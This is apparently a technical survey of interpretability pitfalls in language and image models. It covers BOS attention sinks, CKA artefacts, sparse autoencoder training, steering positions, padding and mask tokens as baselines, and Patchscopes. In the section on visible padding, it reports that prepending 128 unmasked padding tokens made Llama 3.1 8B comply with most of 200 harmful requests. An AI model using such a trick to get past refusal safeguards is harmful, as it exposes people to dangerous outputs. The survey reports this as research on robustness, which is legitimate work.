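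Cárdenas Piepereit first checked whether each of four models gives related words similar states, using 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of synonyms. Each word's vector was an average over its tokens. During debugging, the causal models gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, because a single early token dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit then excluded position zero in the causal models and special tokens in all four models.

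Once position zero was excluded, the scores could be used to tell pairs apart. Associated words were significantly more similar than chance at all five tested layers in Qwen2 and Mistral, but only at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. In Phi-3, the result fell just short of significance at most layers. Mistral was the only model in which synonyms were significantly more similar than chance at every layer. In untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, none of 20 tests was significant. A researcher who kept position zero could have reported near-perfect similarity for synonyms without noticing that random words scored the same.

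### Comparing two models

Excluding position zero did not make every similarity score reliable. To compare models with each other, Cárdenas Piepereit used three measures, one of which was *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA asks whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' states, with one row per input, and subtract from each column its average. The linear version is

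$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match up to rotation and overall scale. *Procrustes analysis* rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and scores the fit. *Mutual nearest neighbours* finds the inputs closest to each input in either model and counts how many appear on both lists.

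For the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the measures disagreed about whether training makes the models more alike:

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Two networks with random weights score as far more similar than two trained networks on CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates that distort both measures more in trained models. Position zero cannot be the direct cause, since the averages for Qwen2 no longer included it. The study did not remove the large coordinates and recalculate CKA to test this explanation.

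A rough calculation supports half of the explanation. If one coordinate dominates each model's states, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between those two coordinates. For unrelated coordinates and 48 words, the most that 24 pairs can contain, that averages about 0.02, close to the scores for the trained models. The high scores for the untrained models probably have another cause, namely too few words. For two sets of unrelated random vectors with $n$ inputs and $p$ and $q$ coordinates,

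$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)}}$$

Qwen2-0.5B has 896 coordinates and FLAN-T5-base has 768, so 48 random vectors would score about 0.95 without any real alignment.

On the rank-based measure, trained models scored higher than untrained ones, as expected, by a factor of three to six. Cárdenas Piepereit made it the main measure after seeing these results. It is less sensitive to extreme values because it uses only the order of the distances. Extreme values can still distort it, since a coordinate large enough to dominate the distances also determines which inputs are neighbours. The choice of measure also affected whether the causal models resembled each other more than they resembled FLAN-T5. By CKA they did (0.16 to 0.42, against at most 0.11), but by nearest neighbours the two ranges overlapped.

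Large coordinates can also raise CKA. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the hidden states of Qwen3-4B. Before training, the middle layers of the two models had a CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model solved 24.5% of a set of mathematics problems and the larger one 82.9%. A few massive coordinates accounted for much of the apparent match. Removing the largest 1% of coordinates reduced the cosine similarity between the larger model's states and the smaller model's projected states from 0.88 to 0.29.

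They did not measure how much of this came from first tokens, but a few first tokens would be enough to produce it. One state of length 300 among 499 of length 1 accounts for 99.4% of the total squared length. If both models have such long first-token states, CKA mainly measures that shared pattern. Subtracting the column averages removes a state that is the same in every row, but not one that appears in only some rows.

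Large coordinates can inflate a similarity score and still matter for training, so removing them from the measurement has a different effect from removing them from the model or its training. When Yang and colleagues also left them out of the training objective, the smaller model's final score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%.

### Overwriting the state at position zero

Cárdenas Piepereit then trained a small network to translate states between models and tested it on 20 new questions. For the causal models, the translated state was closest to the target model's own state for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5, the rate was 5%, the same as chance.

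The final experiment inserted a translated state into the target model while it generated text. In a pilot, the prompt was a single placeholder token, so the translated state replaced the hidden state at position zero. According to Cárdenas Piepereit, this destroyed the attention mechanism for the rest of the generation. The full experiment therefore used the longer prompt "Answer:" and replaced the state at its last token.

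The explanation is plausible because the translated state would have had an ordinary size and replaced a massive one that many heads rely on. But the study reports no attention weights and no numbers for the failure. The pilot also lacked a repetition penalty, so the output degenerated into repeated symbols whether or not anything was inserted. A proper test would have compared the two positions with the penalty on in both.

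The transfer was unreliable even when the state was inserted at the last token. Each pair of models was tested on 10 questions with three random seeds, and a trial counted as a success if the generated text was closest to the question whose state had been inserted. Transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 succeeded in 23.3% of trials, compared with 0% when the inserted state came from a different question. The two pairs with Mistral as the target scored 0%.

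The positive result rests on seven successes in 30 trials, and its corrected p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold. The test treats the trials as independent although each question appears three times, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes. Cárdenas Piepereit was the only human author, and AI agents wrote the code, ran the analyses and reviewed the manuscript. Public code and success criteria fixed in advance make the work easier to check, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The near-1.000 similarities need less support from this study because they follow directly from averaging over a massive state.

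Changing the first token's state does not always break generation. SinkTrack, a method that Zhu and colleagues tested alongside their own, injects information about the input into the first token at every fifth layer. On four image benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 72.6% to 73.9% and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 77.3% to 74.6%. The damage probably depends on whether the new state still works as a sink, and an ordinary state from another model would not work as one.

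### Why sparse autoencoders leave out BOS

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to break a hidden state into interpretable parts. It turns a state $x$ into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is a *latent*, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable feature of the text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their function $\sigma$ sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each active latent:

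$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training. For the chat version of the model, they also skipped the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, explaining that these have a much larger norm and are the same in every document. Both reasons also apply to BOS. Padding is irrelevant because it represents no text.

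BOS states could dominate an autoencoder's squared error if they were left in the training data. Suppose each text has 1,024 tokens, with a BOS state of length 300 and other states of length 1. BOS then supplies 98.9% of the total squared length. Lieberum and colleagues scale all states so that their average squared length is 1, which would reduce an ordinary state's squared length to 0.011. With a penalty of 0.0006 per latent, one of the values they used, at most 18 latents could reduce the error at an ordinary token by more than their total penalty. With the same penalty, their actual autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B used about 50 latents per token. The autoencoder would therefore describe ordinary text much more crudely, unless the researcher noticed the problem and changed the penalty.

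The BOS state also repeats more than any other. When an autoencoder is trained on every position in texts of 256 tokens, one in every 256 training examples is the identical BOS state. Each text also supplies a state for BOS followed by one token, and these states repeat whenever texts begin with the same common token. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) argues that such repetition shapes what autoencoders learn. It estimates that in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. These latents may reflect word frequency in the training text more than the model's computation.

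Their remedy adds a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry, so that the latents only have to describe what the context adds. They initialize the table by running the model on BOS followed by each token and taking the state at the second position. Without BOS, the token would be at position zero, and its state would mostly reflect that position. The modified autoencoders reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. In a small blind rating of 20 latents per autoencoder, the new latents also seemed to capture more complex features.

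Dropping BOS does not remove this imbalance, because the states just after it remain. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in Gemma 2 9B starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. Overrepresented short contexts would produce this pattern, but early tokens may also be easier to reconstruct because their states contain information from less context.

### The cost of leaving BOS out

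Excluding BOS states from an autoencoder's training becomes a problem when a researcher replaces every hidden state in a layer with its reconstruction, for example to measure how much the autoencoder damages the model's predictions. The autoencoder then has to reconstruct a BOS state unlike anything it was trained on.

Latents may become active at BOS for reasons unrelated to their usual meaning. Suppose a latent's input weights have length 1. A BOS state of length 300 with a cosine of only 0.01 to those weights gives the latent an input of 3 before the bias, while an ordinary state of length 1 that matches them perfectly gives it an input of 1. A list of the texts that activate this latent most could then consist entirely of BOS tokens.

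The reconstruction may also fail to reproduce the massive coordinates. Losing them completely would resemble setting them to zero, which damaged Gemma 2 2B badly but Gemma 2 9B only slightly in tests by Owen and colleagues. It would be wrong to blame such damage on poor features for ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues also excluded special tokens from their evaluation scores, so those scores do not measure how well the autoencoders handle BOS. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much reconstructing the BOS state damages the model. Keeping the original BOS state and reconstructing only the other positions avoids both errors.

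### High-norm tokens in image models

Autoencoders can learn to represent very large states when training includes them. *Beyond Semantics* examines this in vision transformers, where some image patches have unusually large norms, using autoencoders trained on randomly chosen patches, including the high-norm ones. In the base version of DINOv2, the unexplained share of the variance was 0.1% for high-norm patches and 3.9% for all patches. High-norm patches also activated only about 7 latents, compared with 29 on average. Eleven other image models also showed lower error and fewer active latents for these patches.

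Including the large states in training could have done harm even if the autoencoders reconstruct them well. Testing this would require training a second set of autoencoders without those states and comparing the two sets on ordinary patches. The original autoencoders use a fixed average number of active latents and no penalty per latent, so the scaling problem in Gemma Scope's method would affect them less.

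The image results suggest another way that large states distort averages. High-norm patches mostly activate latents that depend strongly on the surrounding image. Removing this group of latents from the patches before averaging over the image helped a simple classifier recognise the image's category in all three model families tested outside CLIP, at every size. The same removal changed little on a task that labels each patch separately, so the context-dependent part was apparently a hindrance mainly in the average. However, unlike BOS in a causal language model, these patches can receive information from the whole image, so discarding them could also discard useful information.

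### Steering the first position

Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs, for instance to make its output more polite. Researchers often add the vector at every prompt token, which can include position zero, where the effect is hard to predict. In the middle layers, a vector of length 1 added at right angles to an ordinary state of length 1 makes up 71% of the result after normalisation, but only 0.3% when added to a position-zero state of length 300. If a head gives 90% of its attention to position zero and 10% to the text, position zero would then supply about 4% of the steering signal the head passes on.

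Adding a small vector can still change the attention sink's key. In Dial's GPT-2 experiment, slightly changing one coordinate at position zero after normalisation shifted attention in nearly all later heads. Steering in the earliest layers could have a larger effect, because the state at position zero is still of ordinary size there and the added vector might interfere with the mechanism that later amplifies that state.

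The direct test would steer every prompt position in one run and every position except the first in another, with the same vector and strength. No published comparison of this kind seems to exist. Gao and colleagues come close with four choices: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, and all tokens. For each choice, they looked for the strength at which most outputs began to break down:

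| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The two choices that include the first token break the output at a tenth or less of the steering strength that the others allow. The attention sink may be the cause, but steering the whole prompt also changes every other prompt token, so the output might break at equally low strengths with the first token left out.

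*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a choice between steering all tokens and steering only generated ones, which also does not isolate the effect of steering at BOS. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares attention maps in Gemma 2 2B and finds that a method that steers only the prompt preserves them better than an alternative, which greatly weakens attention among the instruction's words. Because attention weights sum to one, the lost attention must have gone elsewhere, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of steering at BOS either.

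Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start steering at the last prompt token and stop after a short span, sometimes after that single token, so the method avoids position zero whenever the prompt is longer than one token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering throughout generation gives, with less harm to the model's general abilities.

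## What happens when padding, unknown or mask tokens stand in for text?

Software adds padding tokens so that prompts of different lengths fit into one batch. Researchers also replace a word with a padding, unknown or mask token to measure how much the word mattered. Padding often affects the results when it should change nothing, and a replacement token often does more than remove the word.

### Why masked padding should have no effect

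Suppose a batch contains one prompt of eight tokens and one of five. The software adds three padding tokens to the shorter prompt and gives the model an attention mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. If $m_j$ is the entry for position $j$ and $s_{ij}$ is a head's score for that position, the attention weight becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} m_n\,e^{s_{in}}}$$

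A padding token gets an attention weight of zero and drops out of the softmax denominator, so it takes no attention away from the real tokens. The feed-forward networks cannot carry information from the padding to the real tokens either. Every real token therefore has the same hidden state at every layer as it would without padding, apart from rounding error, provided it keeps its position number. The first real token still attends only to itself and can become the attention sink.

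In a causal model, padding after the text (right padding) cannot affect the real tokens even if the attention mask is missing, because the causal mask hides it from them. Only the attention mask hides padding that comes before the text (left padding). Text generation normally uses left padding because the model continues from the last position, which must hold a real token.

### How padding gains an effect

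The simplest error is leaving out the attention mask. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Hugging Face's Transformers library, this makes the model treat padding as real input. With left padding, a padding token then occupies position zero, and a BOS token is in the middle of the input.

The harm this does depends on whether the padding attracts attention. In models with rotary embeddings, the padding tokens at the start either all become sinks or none do, as with any repeated token. In the earlier worked example, a sink took 90% of a head's attention and nine content tokens shared the other 10%. Eight visible padding tokens that each scored as high as that sink would cut the content tokens' combined share to 1.2%. If each scored only as high as a content token, that share would be 9.2%.

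Padding can also shift position numbers. If the software counts from the start of the padded row, the first real token of the five-token prompt gets number 3 instead of 0. This is harmless with rotary embeddings, because a score depends only on the distance between two tokens. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, a shift of $p$ cancels out:

$$(R_{i+p}\,q_i)\cdot(R_{j+p}\,k_j) = (R_i\,q_i)\cdot(R_j\,k_j)$$

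However, GPT-2's attention sink depends on the learned vector for the first position, so left padding with uncorrected position numbers could destroy the sink even if the attention mask is correct. Numbering only the real tokens, starting from zero, fixes this.

Himelstein and colleagues also warn against using the end-of-sequence token as padding. If left unmasked, it can signal the end of a document. Masking it can also cause errors, because some programs mask every token that matches the padding token, including genuine end-of-sequence tokens. In GPT-2, the end-of-sequence token often also serves as BOS, so such a mask could hide the attention sink.

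Other errors occur after the model has run. With right padding, the last position in a row holds padding whenever the prompt is shorter than the longest one in the batch, so a researcher who reads or patches "the last position" gets the wrong state. Averages over positions have a similar problem. Suppose two texts have 5 real tokens and 15 padding tokens each, and the averages over their real tokens are at right angles. If every padding state is one fixed vector of the same length as these averages, at right angles to both, averaging over all 20 positions gives the texts a cosine similarity of 0.9. Unlike the distortion from first-token states, this requires no unusually large vectors. Averaging over the real tokens alone avoids it:

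$$\bar h = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,h_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

### Padding left visible on purpose

Himelstein and colleagues measured the damage from a missing mask by placing up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and marking them all as real input. They tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

For 128 ordinary prompts, researchers compared the models' activations with and without padding and averaged the cosine similarity over all layers. The similarity fell most in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 1.8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Answer quality followed a similar pattern. On 128 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four or more padding tokens greatly worsened the answers of both Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B, while the Gemma models' answers stayed about as good and sometimes improved. When the prompt was "Are you a human?", Llama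 2 7B still gave a sensible answer after four padding tokens, but it gave no answer after eight and produced a jumble of words and digits after sixteen.

Padding harmed Llama 3.1 8B much less on these measures, but it made the model less safe in a test with 200 harmful requests. The model refused most of them with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% at 128. Padding also changed its answers on a test of social stereotypes, in no consistent direction. Bias about age fell as padding increased, while bias about physical appearance in ambiguous questions rose up to 16 padding tokens and then fell.

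The most relevant result for interpretability research is about the *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless prompts. Padding changed this direction in much the same way as it changed the activations. Himelstein and colleagues gave every prompt the same amount of padding, but in an ordinary batch shorter prompts get more. If the harmful prompts were shorter and the attention mask was missing, the calculated direction would partly reflect the amount of padding.

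All of these effects depend on the padding being visible to the model. With a correct mask and correct position numbers, the similarity would be 1 regardless of the amount of padding, and the answers would not change. Himelstein and colleagues do not report a run with masked padding that could have confirmed this. They also did not try other meaningless prefixes, such as 128 line breaks, so the results do not show whether padding tokens are especially harmful or any long, strange prefix would have the same effect.

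The study also doesn't establish how padding causes the damage. In a causal model, padding before the text cannot hold any information about that text, so the damage must have another source, such as redistributed attention or unfamiliar hidden states. Padding tokens may not have become attention sinks, because training may have barely changed their embeddings. Training also barely changed the embeddings of most of the few tokens that develop no massive activations at position zero.

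### Padding that holds part of the prompt

Padding can hold information in text-to-image models. A text encoder converts the prompt into a fixed number of vectors (77 in Stable Diffusion XL and 512 in FLUX), with padding after the text. A diffusion model then turns random noise into an image over many steps, guided by those vectors. These models do not mask the padding, and because it comes after the text, it can attend to the text even under a causal mask.

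Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested whether six text-to-image models use the padding. They encoded each prompt as usual, and also encoded a row of only padding to get "clean" padding vectors with no trace of the prompt. They then replaced the vectors at either the prompt's positions or the padding positions with clean ones and generated an image. This is a form of activation patching that preserves the length of the input. If an image still shows what the prompt described after the vectors at the prompt's positions have been replaced, the padding must have held that content.

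They generated 5,000 images per condition from 500 prompts. For five of the models, the table gives the KID score, which measures the distance between these images and those from the intact encoding, with lower scores meaning closer.

| Model | Text encoder during image training | Only prompt positions intact | Only padding intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
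| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the models with frozen encoders, the encoded padding was unnecessary. But in LLaMA-UNet, which joins a Llama language model to an image generator, images generated from the padding alone were closer to the normal images than those generated from the prompt's own positions. Most of the information was in the padding nearest the text. Images from the first fifth of the padding scored 0.30 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

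The five models differ in more than how their encoders were trained, so the table alone does not show that training put the information there. A test within LLaMA-UNet supports the idea that it did. Training adapted this model's language model through a small set of added weights. When Toker and colleagues scaled these weights down, fewer padding positions carried recognisable content.

Padding can also acquire information while the image takes shape. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, the image attends to the text vectors but never changes them. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, image and text attend to each other, so a padding vector that starts out empty can be filled later. To test this in FLUX, Toker and colleagues made their replacements before every attention block at every step. They used a similarity score to compare the results with the prompt and with the normal image:

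| Vectors kept intact in FLUX | Similarity to the prompt | Similarity to the normal image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt positions | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The prompt's positions were enough to produce what the prompt described, but the padding contributed to how the picture looked. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cozy style but not the scene.

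Some special tokens contain nearly all the information in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL use the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures using the end-of-sequence token's state. When only that token's vector was left intact, the images matched the prompt almost as well as normal ones, scoring 0.31 instead of 0.33 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.30 instead of 0.34 in XL. This doesn't apply to masked padding in ordinary language models, because real tokens can't attend to it.

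### Blanking out a word

A common way to measure a word's importance is to remove it and see how much the output changes. Researchers usually put another token in its place so that the other words keep their positions. The measured change then has two parts, the loss of the word and the arrival of the replacement. Let $f(x)$ be the output for the text $x$, let $f(x^{i \to r})$ be the output when token $r$ replaces word $i$, and let $\bar f_i$ be the average output over all the words that could plausibly stand there. Then

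$$f(x) - f(x^{i \to r}) = \underbrace{f(x) - \bar f_i}_{\text{loss of the word}} + \underbrace{\bar f_i - f(x^{i \to r})}_{\text{arrival of the replacement}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was amazing" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability averages 0.65 over plausible last words but drops to 0.40 when an unknown token replaces "amazing". The measured importance of "amazing" is therefore 0.55, but only 0.30 of that comes from the word and the other 0.25 comes from the unknown token. The same error can make an irrelevant word look important. If replacing "The" with an unknown token lowers the probability to 0.80, "The" gets an importance of 0.15 even if no ordinary word in its place would have changed the output.

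Each method of removal has its own side effects:

| Method | Do later words move? | What other words can attend to there | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes | Nothing | Words that were apart become neighbours |
| Unknown token | No | A token that is rare in training | The model reacts to the token itself |
| Mask token | No | A sign that a word is hidden | The model infers the word from its context |
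| Padding token | No | A vector that training may never have adjusted | The effect is arbitrary or signals the end of the text |
| Attention masking | No | Nothing | Other words gain attention, and a sink may disappear |

In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) argue for replacing words with the unknown token rather than deleting them in BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. In their example sentence, "is" stands between "metric" and "amazing", and the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting "is" raised the weight to 0.12, while replacing it with an unknown token raised it only to 0.08. They attribute the larger change to the two words becoming neighbours.

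Deletion also raises the remaining weights because they have to sum to one. In a single head, that alone would explain a rise from 0.07 to 0.12 only if "is" had received 42% of the attention from "metric", so the explanation based on position is plausible. But the example covers one pair of words in one sentence, and it measures only attention. An unknown token could leave attention almost unchanged while its value vector still pushed the classifier towards a particular answer.

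Mylonas and colleagues reject the mask token because BERT learned to fill it in, so they expect masking to make words look less important than they are. This is a flaw if the experiment is meant to test whether the model relied on a word when it was visible, but not if it is meant to measure how much the word adds to the others. In "Paris is the capital of France", for example, a model can infer a hidden "France" from the rest, so masking it correctly shows that the word adds little.

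### Whole inputs made of masks or padding

The choice of token matters even more for *integrated gradients*, a method that explains an output by comparing the input with an empty *baseline*. It moves gradually from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each coordinate $k$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_k \text{IG}_k = F(x) - F(x')$$

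The second equation shows that the scores explain only the difference from the baseline. A baseline that already produces a strong output therefore distorts them. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured that output for inputs made entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding:

| Input made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
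|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If the output for a text of 100 tokens were 3.0, the attributions to its words would add up to 2.93 with masks as the baseline, but only 1.88 with padding. The method's inventors recommended a baseline with an output near zero, and masks come closer to that than padding does, but only in longer inputs. An output near zero shows that the model leans towards neither answer, but not that it processes a row of masks as if there were no text.

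Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, also prefers masks, but for a different reason. The paper argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to a word with a definite meaning, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that padding works badly because training did change its embedding. The two explanations cannot both be true of the same model, and neither study tested its explanation directly.

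Enguehard also changed the procedure to replace one word at a time while leaving the others intact. Ordinary integrated gradients worked much better with masks than with padding, but the new version worked about equally well with either. The choice of token therefore seems to matter most when the token fills the whole input, leaving no ordinary text.

Both studies judged their methods partly by masking the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the prediction changed. For BERT on one set of film reviews, masking the top 20% changed the prediction by 0.392 with Enguehard's method and 0.345 with ordinary integrated gradients. This test has the same weakness as the methods it compares, because part of the change may be a reaction to the masks. A ranking could score well because its top positions are ones where a mask is especially disruptive.

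### Six ways to remove an image

In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to remove tokens from the input of a model that processes images and text. They wanted to measure how much such models answer from habit, for example by calling a banana yellow when the picture shows otherwise. They removed many random combinations of image and question tokens and calculated each token's average effect on the answer. They used these effects to calculate a bias score, which is higher when the model relies more on what it would have answered without the image.

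They compared six removal methods on 100 questions, using Qwen3-VL-4B. The table's second column gives, for each method, the distance between the model's answers with the whole image removed and its answers to the text alone. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the questions by bias score agreed with the ranking from attention masking.

| Method of removal | Distance from text-only answers | Average bias score, wrong answers | Agreement in ranking |
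|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | +0.181 | – |
| Padding token's embedding | 1.45 | +0.034 | 0.986 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.154 | 0.947 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.030 | 0.971 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | +0.138 | 0.982 |

The methods largely agreed on which questions showed more bias, but not on how much bias they showed. On questions that the model got wrong, the average score was positive with three methods and negative with the other three. A study that only ranks its inputs could therefore use any of these methods, but the choice of method could change the conclusions of a study that interprets the sign of a score.

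Attention masking came closest to the text-only answers, so it suits studies of what the model would do without the image. Some difference remained, perhaps because the masked image still takes up positions in the sequence. Using text-only answers as the standard also favours masking from the start, since a black or blurred image is still an image. The evidence about removing words is weaker, because the methods with black, grey and blurred images all used attention masking to remove question tokens.

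Another drawback of attention masking is that masking a sink greatly increases the attention to everything else. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues avoided the most likely case, masking a sink at the start of the input, because they never removed the fixed tokens of the chat format. A researcher who masks every token in turn, including the first, would mask any sink there.

### Why a mask token suits some models and not others

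A mask token works best in a model trained to predict hidden words, such as BERT. The model's state at a mask reflects the words that could plausibly appear there, which brings the output close to the average $\bar f_i$ in the formula above. But BERT's training hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a text made entirely of masks is still unusual input. A classifier built on BERT may also have been trained for its own task without any masks.

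Most models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, and adding one would introduce an untrained embedding. Enguehard recommends padding for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend padding or a zero vector for GPT models in general. Neither is truly equivalent to a mask, because GPT-2 wasn't trained to treat padding or zeros as a missing word. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't define a padding token either, so in practice the replacement is often its end-of-text token.

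Some recent models learn from masks on a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masks. For each training text, such a model draws a level $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability $t$, and learns to restore the set $M(x_t)$ of masked tokens from the corrupted text $x_t$:

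$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M(x_t)|}\sum_{i \in M(x_t)} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Training therefore covers texts with anything from a single mask to almost all masks. Madsen and colleagues argue that this gives the model a learned state for "no information at this position", so masking a word no longer creates an out-of-distribution input. That removes the main objection to replacement tokens, but a mask still indicates a hidden word rather than no word, and the model can infer that word from its context, as BERT does.

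### Placeholders in Patchscopes

Placeholder tokens also serve as slots for hidden states that a researcher wants a model to put into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a method that inserts a hidden state from one prompt into a second prompt that asks about it. To find out whether the state at "States" in "United States" is enough to identify the country's largest city, the researcher takes three steps:

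1. Run the model on a text that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state at "States" in one layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt "The largest city in x" up to a chosen layer.
3. Overwrite the state at "x" with the saved state, and let the model continue.

If the model writes "New York City", the saved state contained enough information for the remaining layers to produce the answer. It might not have contained the answer itself, because those layers can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge.

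The placeholder can interfere with this process. If the researcher overwrites "x" in layer 10, the original states of "x" remain in the layers below. The first word the model writes comes from the overwritten position, but later words can attend to these original states. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the language model Vicuna 13B describe well-known people and things, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less so. They suggest that the remaining states of "x" may cause the decline and give some examples that fit, but they did not test this by removing those states.

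In another comparison, they replaced the example pairs in a prompt for Llama 2 13B with padding tokens, so that the inserted state kept its original position. This prompt generally worked worse than the one with examples. If the model could attend to the padding, that may have contributed, since Himelstein and colleagues found that a few visible padding tokens greatly worsened the chat version's answers.

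The choice of placeholder seems to matter less than where a vector is inserted. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) inserts its vector next to an upside-down question mark and reports similar accuracy with other neutral tokens. Accuracy fell as the insertion moved away from the placeholder, towards either the BOS token or the answer. Disturbing the attention sink might explain some of the loss near BOS, but not the loss in the other direction.

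### What the prompt yields without the state

The prompt may produce the right answer even without the inserted state. A prompt that asks which sport an athlete plays has only a few likely answers, so the model will often guess correctly. The scoring also gives it many chances to do so. In the tests by Ghandeharioun and colleagues on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the method succeeded if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of layer at which to insert the state. If the prompt alone gave the right answer 5% of the time at each layer, and the layers were independent, the method would succeed in 76% of cases. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar outputs, so the real figure would be lower. The classifier they compared the method with, however, had only one guess.

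To measure this, an experimenter has to run the same prompt with "x" left in place and with a state from an unrelated subject, and score both runs by the same rule. If the prompt produced the right sport for 40% of athletes with unrelated states and for 73% with the athletes' own states, only the 33-point difference would be evidence that the state carried information about the athlete.

The inserted state may also reveal nothing beyond the original text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the model the text and the question with no inserted state. It compared the results with those of Patchscopes and LIT, a method that trains a model to answer questions about inserted states. The table gives average accuracy across six kinds of facts.

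| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than asking the model. These tests therefore cannot show that the inserted states reveal anything about the model's internal processing. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states of all its tokens. Answering from the reconstructed text was about as accurate as LIT for most kinds of facts, so a correct description may show only that the state still contains the words of the prompt.

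The model that writes the description can also draw on its own knowledge. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a follow-up study, inserted a state for "broccoli" from a text that described the broccoli as purple, and reports that the model still described it as green. Li and colleagues found a related problem when they gave the describing model facts that the model under study lacked. The describing model often answered with those facts, even though the inserted state could not have contained them.

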